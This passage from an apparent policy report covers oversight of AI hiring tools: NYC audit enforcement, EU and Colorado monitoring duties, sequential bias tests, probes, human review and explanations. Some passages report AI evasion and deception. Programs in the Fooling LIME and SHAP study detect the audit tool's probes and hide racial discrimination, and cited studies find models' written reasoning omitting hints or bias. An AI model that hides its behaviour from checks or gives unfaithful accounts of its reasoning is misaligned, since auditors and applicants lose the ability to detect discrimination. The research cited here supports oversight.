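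The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was four months old. A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced their old report with the new one, so nobody could compare the two years.

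Some published reports also rely on "test data" instead of records of real applicants, and many lack demographic information. Suppose a tool selected 45% of the 200 women and 50% of the 200 men who stated their sex, a ratio of 0.90. Among another 200 applicants who didn't state theirs, it selected 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio for all 600 applicants is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data of this kind could often conceal a ratio below four-fifths. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to run the city's tests, describe similar data problems from the auditor's perspective in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

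### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting.

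Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 names from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. It therefore inspected companies that had at least tried to comply and skipped those that had published nothing.

Otherwise the city waited for complaints, which rarely came. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

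DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller thought the law already allowed such proactive work, whereas *Null Compliance* had read it as giving the department no such power.

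According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the new analysts will have to split their time between those areas and hiring tools.

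*Auditing Work* concludes that New York's law failed to create an effective system of audits. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, because New York let employers decide whether they were covered, gave them a reason to hide bad results, and rarely checked. Nobody knows what would have happened with a public register, a limit on gaps and an inspector. It is also unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, because employers can withhold the audits that would show it.

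The EU avoids part of this problem because its database will give regulators a list of products, though not of the private employers that use them. Colorado has no register, and employers there decide whether a tool materially influenced a decision. If a Denver employer's careers page has no notice, regulators won't be able to tell from the page whether the employer broke the law or decided that it didn't apply, just as they can't tell from a New York employer's website that has no audit.

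### Can a language model check the file?

By some estimates, assessing one system under the EU Act can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500, so companies would like to use a language model for part of the work. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so they had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, such as Article 9 on risk or Article 10 on data. They steered the model towards describing a violation in two thirds of the excerpts.

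Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, then rated the excerpts from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), with three raters per excerpt. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. One rater was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and excluding those two raises the agreement to 0.786.

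Ten language models rated the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' middle rating on all but seven excerpts. Its agreement with that rating, on a similar scale, was 0.863. This doesn't show that it was more reliable than the experts, because its figure and theirs use different formulas, and the middle of three ratings, which leaves out the strictest and most lenient readers, is easier to match than any one person's rating. Some models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and about 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less generous but also less accurate in other respects.

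These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The task itself is a larger limitation. The excerpts stated the faults openly because the researchers had asked for faults to be written in. A real provider is more likely to write that version 4.2 ignores career breaks, and neither a person nor a model can tell from that sentence whether it is true. Someone has to score the two CVs to find out. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that real assessors also use source code and interviews, and that developers might learn to write files that the model rates favourably.

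Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested AI assistants' legal knowledge with 110 open questions about the EU Act. They compared five assistants built for regulatory work with three general-purpose systems. Only two of the five consistently beat the general-purpose systems, mainly because their answers were shorter and their citations more precise. When a simulated user challenged the answers, GPT-5.5 with a basic search of the Act's text got 89.1% of the questions completely right, compared with 87.0% and 86.4% for those two assistants.

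The marking shows how hard it is to write an answer key for this law. Assistants most often failed the question of whether software that organises or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The expected answer was a clear no, and "not necessarily" was marked wrong. But "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, since such software remains high-risk if it profiles people. The questions also describe the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus, so an assistant that gave the new start date for hiring tools could lose marks.

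A provider could reasonably use such a model to find missing sections and contradictions before an auditor arrives. If the risk file lists the gap as four points and the instructions list it as three, a model will probably detect the mismatch. The auditor still has to find out which figure is right and whether the tool on sale produced it.

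## What can technical monitoring contribute?

Technical monitoring means continuously measuring a system while people use it, through its logs, inputs, outputs or internal states. It can catch faults that appear between audits, such as an update that makes a CV-screening tool ignore foreign degrees. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, while Colorado's ADMT Act requires developers only to explain to deployers how to monitor a system.

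### What the laws require

Article 12 of the EU Act requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and that support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. If the CV tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls most of the logs, so an employer that wants to use them should secure access to them in its contract.

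Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must describe how it will do this in a *post-market monitoring plan*, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan. Providers don't need a plan for old designs that Article 111 exempts.

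Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which could include unlawful discrimination against applicants in several EU countries. If the incident breaches a duty that protects fundamental rights, the authority must pass the report to the national bodies that protect those rights.

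These deadlines are hard to apply to discrimination because, unlike with a death, it is not always clear when it has occurred. An employer that sees women's shortlisting rate fall doesn't yet know whether the fall is unlawful, because the tool's criteria may be justified. A provider could use this uncertainty to delay its report. But Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so a cautious provider would send one once it had traced a large gap to its software, and address justification later.

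In Colorado, the developer's instructions must cover monitoring. Draft Rule 5.2 in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* suggests analyzing aggregate data, reviewing the output behind a particular decision, and telling deployers how to adjust the tool to reduce its known risks.

The Colorado General Assembly was firmer about version records. It requires developers to keep version identifiers, change logs and the update notices they sent to deployers, but makes such records optional for deployers. An investigator can therefore expect to learn from the vendor when the CV tool changed, but might not learn from the employer which version rejected a particular applicant.

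### A monitor for the CV tool

Suppose a large employer in Lyon fills one office job a week. Each vacancy attracts 240 women and 360 men, and the tool picks a shortlist of 30.

Besides the time, version, score and rank, each log entry should contain the vacancy, the employer's settings, a code in place of the applicant's name, and the text that the tool extracted from the CV. In the earlier Denver example, the extracted text would have shown that the tool missed the bookkeeping certificate. The employer later adds whether the recruiter opened the CV, what she decided and, for anyone it hired, how the job worked out.

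Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among their checks on human oversight. Such a log can store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes a recorded score, the codes from that entry on no longer match.

The employer and the provider might agree on the following plan, with invented thresholds.

| What they measure | How often | What triggers an investigation | Who acts |
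|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting rates by sex and by age, within each type of job | Weekly | A running test reaches 20 (explained below) | The employer's analyst; the head of recruitment can suspend the tool |
| CVs with a section the tool could not read | Daily | More than 2% of CVs | The employer's IT staff, then the provider |
| Scores of 200 invented CVs, half with a career break | Before every update | The average gap between the halves grows by more than 2 points | The provider's engineers, who hold back the update |
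| Share of applicants with career breaks or foreign degrees | Monthly | A change of more than a quarter | The provider |
| CVs from below the top 30 that recruiters read | Monthly | Fewer than the instructions require | The head of recruitment |

Scoring the same invented CVs after each update separates changes in the software from changes in the applicants. If the tool normally gives the same CV the same score, a different score after an update must come from the new version.

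When a shortlisting rate triggers an investigation, the analyst should first check whether the mix of jobs or applicants has changed. She can then compare the tool's versions and settings, and look at what it extracted from the rejected CVs. The plan should give her a deadline and name someone who can suspend the tool, because otherwise the vacancy may close before the investigation ends.

### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

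Suppose the tool treats men and women alike, and the analyst runs an ordinary significance test on each week's shortlist at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

She should expect 2.6 false alarms a year. A provider that ran the same check for 1,000 such employers should expect about 2,600, or 50 a week, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. Testing the accumulated total each week instead would still leave about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over 50 tests.

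A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real gaps. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the analyst could divide 5% by the 52 weekly tests and require a z of about 3.3 instead of 1.96. There would then be an alarm about women only in weeks when the tool shortlisted three or fewer, whereas a tool that ignored sex would shortlist 12 on average.

A *sequential test* lets her look every week without these problems, because it accumulates evidence and allows for the repeated looks. In one simple version, she decides in advance which gap she wants to detect, such as women being selected at two thirds the rate of men. Women make up 40% of applicants, so with no gap they would be about 40% of the shortlist, and with that gap about 31%. She starts with a figure of 1 and multiplies it each week by:

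(0.31 / 0.40)ʷ × (0.69 / 0.60)ᵐ

Here w is the number of women on that week's shortlist and m the number of men. A week with 12 women and 18 men multiplies the figure by about 0.6, and one with 9 women and 21 men by about 1.9. If there is no gap, the chance that the figure ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many weeks she checks it.

After five weeks with 9 women on each shortlist, the figure is about 25, so she investigates. No single week would have looked unusual, since z is only about 1.1 for each. The running test finds a steady, moderate gap that separate weekly tests would probably miss.

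The test is slow to detect a fault that appears late. After six months of balanced shortlists, the figure would be so close to zero that a new gap of this size would need more than six further months to bring it to 20. The usual remedy is never to let the figure fall below 1. The test then reacts quickly but no longer has the 5% guarantee, so an analyst who does this should expect an occasional false alarm and may want a threshold above 20.

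### Late outcomes, drift and feedback loops

Shortlisting rates don't show whether the tool picks the right people, and evidence of that takes a long time to gather. If the employer hires one person a week and judges each after a year, it needs two years to collect 52 results, and those results cover only people the tool shortlisted.

Interview results give a faster but rougher signal. If shortlisted women pass their interviews more often than shortlisted men, the tool may be applying a stricter standard to women. The interviewers could also prefer women, so this result justifies further investigation but does not establish that the tool is biased.

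To learn about the applicants the tool ranked low, somebody has to read some of their CVs. If recruiters read ten random CVs a week from below the top 30 and judge 26 of the year's 520 to be strong, the rate is 5%. The tool ranked about 29,600 applicants below the top 30 that year, so it probably missed around 1,500 strong ones. At three minutes per CV, reading the sample takes 26 hours a year.

*Drift* means that the applicants, or the link between their CVs and their work, have changed since the provider trained the tool. A local factory may close and send hundreds of people with recent career gaps into the job market, or applicants may start to write their CVs with a chatbot, so that a well-written CV is weaker evidence about its author. Buscemi and colleagues' checklist covers whether the provider monitors such changes and tests how the system behaves under them.

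A general drift measure can miss a change that matters a lot to one group. Banks often use the *population stability index*, which compares the old share of each category, e, with the new share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the share of applicants with a career break doubles from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.08. Many analysts ignore values below 0.1, even though twice the share of applicants would face any penalty the tool applies for breaks. The plan above therefore tracks career breaks separately.

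Drift is harder to see when the tool causes it, as in the earlier example of a tool that retrains itself on each employer's new hires. The new version will look accurate on data that its predecessor chose. The Omnibus allows deployers to use sensitive data to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as they do here. The random CVs from below the shortlist also help, because recruiters' judgments of them give the provider training examples that the tool did not choose.

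### When an update makes a new system

A provider that finds a fault will usually want to retrain the tool, but it will need a new conformity assessment if retraining substantially modifies the tool. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in its original assessment and technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The maker of the CV tool could specify, for example, that the tool will retrain every quarter on the same types of data, and that a new version goes live only if the gap for career breaks stays within five points.

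*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder case. A hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences by age, and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many of the doctors think it needs a full reassessment.

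Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, people judge whether it works properly by the same standards, and it meets those standards to the same degree. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, even though its accuracy hasn't changed, unless the provider planned for the changes. The test is useful because it makes a provider write down those standards before updating the system. Applied strictly, however, it would count a system as new after any small change in a measured error rate. A provider therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance, and the Act does not specify how wide it may be.

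If monitoring at one employer shows no gap, the provider may want to rely on that result for its other customers, but an employer with a different cut-off or different applicants may have a large gap. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for when two copies of a system count as the same. A careful provider would pool results only from employers with similar jobs and settings, and report those settings.

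Colorado requires no new assessment after an update. Its law uses the term "intentional and substantial modification" only for deliberate changes that materially alter a tool's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A version that ranks many applicants differently for the same jobs is therefore only a "material update" in Colorado, but it could be a new system in the EU.

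A quick repair can also destroy evidence. An EU provider must inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. But it must also immediately correct a system that breaks the rules. It can do both by saving a full copy of the faulty version, reporting the incident, and then releasing the repair.

### Looking inside the model

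If the CV tool runs on a language model, the provider can also monitor the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it computes from a CV and on which its answer depends. A *probe* is a small program that predicts a property, such as the applicant's sex, from these numbers. The provider can train a probe on invented CVs that differ only in the first name, then test it on new CVs with the names removed. If the probe predicts sex correctly for 95% of them, the model can evidently infer sex from the rest of the text.

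That doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To find out, the provider has to change the activations and see whether the score moves.

The same technique can remove the influence. Suppose h is the list of activations for one CV, u is the direction in which the average for men differs from the average for women (scaled to length 1), and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The edit replaces h with:

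h′ = h − [(h − m) · u] u

Every applicant then has the same value along that direction, halfway between the two groups, and the rest of the activations are unchanged.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave language models CVs with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to offer an interview. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. The instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

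The models could also infer race from clues such as the applicant's college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so someone who monitored only that reasoning would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the directions for race and sex in open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. They had found the directions with a simple set of invented examples, but the edit also worked in the realistic tests. It usually cut the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The models performed their other tasks nearly as well as before.

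The later studies of outputs support only part of this. Gao and colleagues' results are mostly in the same direction, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that some wording reverses the bias, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps.

None of those three results concerns the edit itself. In another 2025 study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan edited a small Gemma model using a related method and reduced its racial bias by only 37–57%. They also found that the way the model represented race could change with the format of the request. A provider therefore can't assume that a direction found with one set of questions will work with another, and should repeat its paired tests whenever it changes the questions, the model or the edit.

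Like a paired test, the edit deals mainly with direct discrimination. It can stop the CV tool from reacting to an applicant's sex, but it leaves a penalty for career breaks in place. An employer that rents a model through another company's interface usually can't make the edit, because it has no access to the model's activations.

### What each technique can prove

| Technique | Duty for which it is evidence | What it leaves open |
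|---|---|---|
| Event logs | EU: record-keeping (Articles 12, 19 and 26). Colorado: records of compliance | Whether a ranking was right |
| Running group rates | EU: monitoring after sale (Article 72) and updating the risk file (Article 9) | Why the gap exists |
| Invented CVs scored before each update | EU: accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Colorado: deciding whether to notify customers | The effect on real applicants |
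| Drift measures | EU: monitoring after sale; suitable input data (Article 26) | Whether the change harms anyone |
| Probes | EU: looking for bias (Articles 9 and 10) | Whether the model uses what it can infer |
| Edits with paired tests | EU: reducing a risk by design (Article 9) | Indirect discrimination through other inputs |

Monitoring cannot establish whether a gap is justified. Suppose the CV tool gives points for fluent German, and fewer applicants of one ethnic origin reach the shortlist as a result. The monitor will show the same gap whether the job is to answer calls from customers in Munich or to pack boxes in Lyon. Someone has to examine the job to decide whether it requires German, and a judge may disagree with the employer's conclusion.

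Monitoring can't make an unlawful purpose lawful. The EU normally bans software that infers job applicants' emotions from their faces, even if it has identical error rates for every group, complete logs and no drift.

### The privacy of applicants and recruiters

A useful log also contains detailed personal data on thousands of people the employer rejected. EU data protection law allows the employer to keep personal data only as long as it needs them, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An employer will struggle to justify keeping every CV for years in case it needs to investigate something.

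The running test helps here because it needs only four numbers a week: how many women and men applied, and how many of each reached the shortlist. The employer can store those totals for years and delete the individual entries much sooner. Very small groups remain a problem because a total of one describes a single person. If only one applicant in a week came from a particular ethnic group, the employer should combine several weeks before storing the figure.

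Ethnic origin, health and other sensitive data are also harder to monitor permanently, because the deletion rule in Article 4a is better suited to tests of limited duration. An employer in Lyon might monitor sex and age all year but ask applicants about ethnic origin for only three months, if it can show that testing with invented CVs would not be enough. A probe's predictions of real applicants' ethnic origin are probably sensitive data too, but the probe can be trained on invented people without using sensitive data.

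The log also records the recruiter's work. To show that she reviewed applications independently, the employer may want to know which CVs she opened and for how long, which amounts to monitoring her minute by minute. French law requires the employer to tell her about such a system in advance, and larger employers must also consult their works council. If the employer used AI to rate recruiters from these logs, that software would probably be a high-risk system itself.

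The employer could limit the intrusion by reporting figures for the whole team and opening one person's records only during an investigation. It would lose little by doing so, because a recruiter who knows her manager counts every CV she opens can easily open 50 without reading any.

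## Do human review and explanations protect people?

The EU AI Act and Colorado's ADMT Act both rely on human reviewers, but a recruiter who opens CVs without reading them protects nobody. The EU law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and overrule them. Colorado's lets a rejected applicant ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Both laws also entitle people to some explanation. But in recent experiments, reviewers mostly went along with biased recommendations. They have done better where they had information that the software lacked.

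### Oversight and explanation in the EU

Article 14 of the EU Act mainly covers design. The provider must build the CV tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its scores correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool. For example, the provider might add a button that lets overseers move an applicant onto the shortlist. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

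The employer in Lyon must appoint an overseer, but that person has no duty to look at any particular rejection. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two of them must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for the answer. Because the exemption for old designs applies to the whole Act, an applicant ranked low in 2029 by an unchanged 2027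 tool probably can't use Article 86.

She may still have rights under EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. A company may make such a decision only if a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

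Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have widened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a loan after a German credit agency scored the applicant. The Court held that the agency's scoring was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. A bank therefore can't escape the rules just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The 570 applicants in Lyon whose CVs nobody opened have a good argument that software alone rejected them.

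*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

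These explanation rights apply to automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it is most useful where a person made the final decision based on the system's output.

### Colorado's meaningful human review

In Colorado, human review starts when someone who has had an adverse outcome requests it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition of *meaningful human review*, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, but does not need the source code.

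| | EU AI Act | Colorado ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a person gets involved | While the system is in use | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| What the person must be able to do | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop the system | Approve, modify or override the decision |
| Must anyone re-examine an individual decision? | Generally no | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Must the reviewer look at primary evidence? | Not expressly | Yes |
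| Explanation | On request, under Article 86 | Within thirty days, without a request |

For an individual applicant who asks, Colorado's right to review is stronger than anything in the EU AI Act.

The attorney general's August draft rules added that, where feasible, the reviewer must be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the employer must protect her from retaliation. She may not use an ADMT to help with the review. The employer has ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review and send its reasons. Those reasons must address the applicant's evidence instead of describing how the tool works.

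Crenshaw complained that the October version, Rule 8.7, was still more prescriptive than the statute, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. He left out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which do the most to prevent reviewers from simply signing off. EPIC's counsel, by contrast, objected at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. The adopted text may differ from both drafts.

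The August draft also distinguished two kinds of review. If the tool seems to have malfunctioned, the employer may repair it and run the decision again. If the tool used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to read the applicant's evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's software counts rule violations against a tenant even though an investigation cleared him. Running the software again wouldn't correct that error, so a person has to read the file.

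Another of the draft's examples is harder to reconcile with the statute. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. The draft accepts this as meaningful human review, but the statute requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence. Checking that the software applied the cut-off correctly also can't help a customer whose complaint is about the cut-off itself.

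### When is a review commercially reasonable?

Under the August draft, whether a human review is reasonable depends on factors including how serious and reversible the harm is, what the review would cost, how large the company is, and whether it has qualified reviewers. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. Ogletree thinks dismissals could trigger this presumption too.

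A rejected job applicant has a weaker case. Suppose one in ten of the 570 people whom the Denver employer rejects asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour, including the written reasons. The reviews would take 28.5 hours in total, while reading all 600 CVs at three minutes each would have taken 30 hours. The employer could argue that the reviews cancel out the time the tool saves, and the applicants could reply that the employer saved that time by not reading their CVs. The draft's factors don't settle which argument is right.

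A review, like a correction, may come too late. If the bookkeeping applicant asks for a review on 14 April, the employer has until 29 May to answer.

In California, a business can offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision in place of the opt-out, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

### Do reviewers catch biased recommendations?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, while others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

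The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory systems' recommendations equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less gender-biased, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. Participants later said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

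*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a different design. 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations, with and without a simulated AI system. They chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they worked alone or with a system whose recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some people followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening made people 13% more likely to choose a candidate who didn't fit racial stereotypes for the job.

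Neither study put real jobs at stake, and Wilson and colleagues' system was a simulation. A recruiter who will have to work with the person she picks may take more care. But she may also have 600 applications to review in one afternoon, which is harder than the task in either experiment. The two studies agree closely enough that an employer shouldn't count on a recruiter to correct a biased ranking, especially since she judges one file at a time and normally never sees the totals.

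### When review has helped

The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Software gives them a risk score for each family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

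*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same office. If staff had always followed the software, the difference between the rates at which they investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. Their actual decisions reduced it to 9%.

The hotline staff had information that the score left out, because they had taken the call. A recruiter who reads the same CV as the tool has no extra information, but an interviewer does. This is consistent with *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the system when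 the system was better.

The order in which reviewers work also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting a recommendation, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI system's answer. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. People also disliked them most, so an employer that adopts one should expect complaints from its recruiters. The employer would also get a record that can help rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence.

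In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green goes further and argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable and shifting blame from the people who bought it to the reviewer who missed its mistakes. He would require agencies to produce evidence that people can do the oversight before they adopt a tool. This requirement seems right for the first sift in hiring, where the evidence is poor. His argument is less persuasive against review on request, since an applicant who sends a missing certificate gives the reviewer the kind of new information that helped in Allegheny County.

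### How software produces reasons

The bookkeeping applicant scored 41 because of her 14-month gap and the certificate that the tool missed. Suppose the vendor runs the tool on altered versions of her CV and gets these invented scores:

| | Certificate read | Certificate missed |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 60 | 55 |
| 14-month gap | 50 | 41 |

*Feature attribution* divides the difference between two scores among the inputs. One common version, the Shapley value, changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the effects. Compared with the 60 she would get with neither problem:

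Effect of the gap = ½ [(50 − 60) + (41 − 55)] = −12

Effect of the missed certificate = ½ [(55 − 60) + (41 − 50)] = −7

The two add up to 19, which is the whole difference between 60 and 41. A letter could truthfully give the gap as the main reason and the certificate as the other reason.

But the result depends on the comparison. If the vendor compares her with a typical applicant who has no gap and no certificate either, the starting score is 55. The gap then accounts for the whole 14-point difference, so the letter would omit the certificate, the one reason she can prove wrong. Attribution can also spread one penalty over several related inputs, such as the length of the gap and total years of experience, so that none of them looks important.

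A vendor can even defeat the method on purpose. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built programs that discriminated by race and tested them with these two popular attribution tools, which feed a program many artificial variations of a case. The programs detected the variations and did not use race when processing them, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs.

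A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have produced a different result. If the shortlist required a score of 54, the applicant would have reached it without the gap (55) but not with the certificate alone (50). This form is easy to understand and resembles what the Court accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But there are usually many such changes. Five more years of experience might also have put her on the shortlist, and an employer could truthfully report that change without mentioning the penalty for gaps.

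A tool that runs on a language model can also write its own explanation of a score. The model generates it like any other text, by producing plausible words, so the explanation may not describe what determined the score. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured this by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues changed details in questions and compared the details that affected the models' answers with those the explanations mentioned. Some explanations left out the influence of social bias, much as the written reasoning did in Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests.

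All of those models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more or less truthful explanations. An employer should therefore test a model's explanation before relying on it, for example in a rejection letter.

Plausible explanations can also make human review worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

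### If the employer can't explain

Under Rule 6.4(B) of Colorado's August draft, a deployer would break the law if it couldn't explain how the tool materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or couldn't accurately give the main reasons for that influence. An employer couldn't defend itself by saying that the vendor refused to provide the information. The statute allows for missing developer information only in the additional details that people can request, not in the description of the tool's role.

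How demanding this would be depends on how "accurately" is read. If it means a full account of the calculation, an employer could hardly use a language model to rank applicants. If a tested approximation is enough, most tools could pass, including the bookkeeping example. The second reading is more workable, provided someone has tested the approximation.

An accurate explanation of a score can still leave out the employer's choices. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill separates the factors behind an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Her submission to the attorney general gives the example of an applicant with four recorded months of relevant experience where the employer wanted twelve. The applicant has nothing to dispute if he is told only that the employer considered "employment information", but if he is given both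 figures he can check the record or question the requirement. In Denver, the gap was the factor behind the tool's output, but the employer's decision to read only 30 CVs was part of the reason for the rejection. Article 86 seems to cover both, since it requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor will probably start with the *override rate*, the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* argued that the rules should be based on whether a reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the tool, not whether she routinely does. That is partly right, because a reviewer with a good tool should rarely need to overrule it. But an auditor should look more closely if no reviewer has overridden the tool in 10,000 cases.

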